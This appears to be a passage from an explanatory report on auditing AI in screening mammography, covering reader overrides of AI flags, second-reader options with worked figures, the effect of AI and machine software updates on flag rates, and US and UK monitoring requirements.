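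The effect on recalls also depends on who settles disagreements. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that recalls fell by 20% in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one after each introduced AI. The review attributes such differences to the threshold and the arbitration rules, not the algorithm. A service that loosens its threshold without changing how it arbitrates may just create more flags for the panel to dismiss.

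**Supplying earlier images to the software.** GEMINI's senior readers often dismissed flags after comparing the new mammogram with earlier ones. Software that made this comparison itself might avoid many of those flags. The service would have to retrieve old images, sometimes from other hospitals, and test the new scores. It might also need a different product. The comparison can't help at a woman's first screen.

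**Retraining readers.** Half a day's training for ten readers takes about 40 hours of their time, which is probably best spent reviewing the service's own missed cancers. According to *Breast screening*, studying interval cancers with subtle signs has made readers better at detecting small cancers. There is less evidence that training helps readers decide when to accept a flag, so the service should repeat its random review afterwards.

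**Sending the highest-scoring overrides to a second reader.** Suppose that a third of the 18 missed cancers in the invented service are among the 90 overrides with the highest scores. If the second reader performs like the colleague in Anna's case, recalling 60% of the women with cancer and 5% of the others, the results would be roughly:

| Overrides sent to a second reader | Reading time at three minutes each | Cancers found | Needless recalls |
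|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The 90 with the highest scores | 4.5 hours | 4 | 4 |
| All 900 | 45 hours | 11 | 44 |

The first option finds roughly one cancer per hour of reading, compared with one every four hours for the second, but it leaves 14 cancers unfound instead of seven. The service can check the assumption behind these figures by comparing the scores of the missed cancers with those of other overrides.

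### When an update makes old figures unreliable

An audit covers one version of the software working with one set of machines. Larsen and colleagues ran an old and a new version of Transpara on the same 117,709 examinations. With the new version, the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. Among the 200 interval cancers, the number with the top score hardly changed, from 90 to 89, but 23 cancers gained the top score and 24 lost it.

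The readers would therefore see different flags after the update. An old estimate of how many cancers they dismissed might no longer apply, and a reader who had learned how the software behaved would have to learn it again. The flag rate alone would not have shown the change, because the share of all examinations with the top score rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

Approval of an update doesn't necessarily show how readers will respond to it. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market*, a review of products on the American market, lists studies with radiologists for Transpara versions 1.3 and 1.6, but only tests of the software on its own for versions 1.5 and 1.7.

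Updates to the mammography machines can cause larger problems. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) reports that AI recalls roughly tripled after new software was installed on the machines, although the AI had not changed. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for each version of that software.

A national programme uses many such versions. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected data on 498 British machines from 2023 and early 2024. They found seven models, with up to seven software versions of a single model in use. They note that one upgrade greatly increased AI recalls, although the change it made to the images was hardly visible to the human eye. Radiologists can't be expected to notice such a change, but each image file records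 the machine's software version, so a hospital can log it automatically with every flag.

Before updating the AI, a hospital should run the old and new versions on the same stored examinations, including some in which its readers missed a cancer. It should check which women gain or lose a flag, as well as the total number of flags. After the update, it should count overrides separately from those made under the old version.

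A service should also watch the flag rate closely in the first weeks, because one adjustment to the AI's threshold may not be enough. Kelly's team reviewed the rate after about two weeks in live services, aiming to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. At one service, the AI still recalled 10% of women after the team tightened the threshold, while the first reader recalled 4.7%.

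Weekly figures will reveal only large changes in the flag rate. A service that screens 400 women a week and flags 5% of them expects about 20 flags, though chance alone could easily produce anything from 11 to 29. A threefold rise to 60 would be obvious in the first week, but a rise to 6% would add only four flags a week and could go unnoticed for months.

### Monitoring programmes and requirements

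In the United States, the American College of Radiology's practice parameter took effect on 1 October 2026. It advises practices to monitor each AI model's performance, keep an inventory of versions, and review possible AI-related harm in their existing peer-learning meetings. Makers should tell customers before releasing a new version. Tracking how often readers override the AI is optional, and the college presents it as a way to find users who need support or models that perform badly.

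The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry lets hospitals compare their results with national figures. According to Axis Imaging News' *ACR Launches AI Quality Registry*, the registry also tracks changes in imaging equipment, protocols and software versions. This could help a hospital trace the cause of a sudden rise in flags. But the registry judges the AI by the radiologist's report, so a correct flag that the radiologist wrongly overrides initially counts against the AI. The college gives hospitals a tool to investigate such disagreements locally. Even if the registry added cancer detection to its supported uses, a hospital would still need cancer records to find the flags its radiologists were wrong to override.

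England has stronger arrangements for tracking outcomes, though they were not designed for AI. *Breast screening best practice guidance on leading a breast screening service* makes each service's director responsible for completing and reporting mandatory audits, including those of interval cancers. NHS England also inspects services, and its *Screening Quality Assurance visit report* describes a May 2025 visit to Nottingham. The interval cancer categories describe what the earlier mammogram showed. To audit overrides, a service would also need to record whether the software flagged the woman, where it put the mark and what the reader did.

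The EDITH trial will collect some of the missing evidence. According to the University of Warwick's *Information for the public*, researchers at about 30 centres will measure interval cancers, recalls, workload and how well each AI system works for different groups of women. The Royal College of Radiologists asks departments to track disagreement rates, but these have the same weakness as an override rate unless someone also follows up the patients.

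Device regulators mainly place duties on makers. In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require makers to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents. In the US, the FDA can approve a maker's plan for future changes, which lets the maker release updates within that plan without a new application. A hospital may then receive several authorised versions of a device before one group of women returns for their next screen.

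Rules about AI updates can also overlook changes to the equipment used with it. The UK's *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021), since withdrawn, treated routine AI upgrades as minor if they did not fundamentally alter the test's performance, and required a new application for significant ones. In the case de Vries and Colosimo's team studied, the AI had not changed. Mackenzie and colleagues argue that AI suppliers, machine manufacturers, screening units and medical physics services all share responsibility for preventing such problems. A hospital should name one person who must be told about every planned change to the AI or the machines and can delay it until someone has tested the flags.
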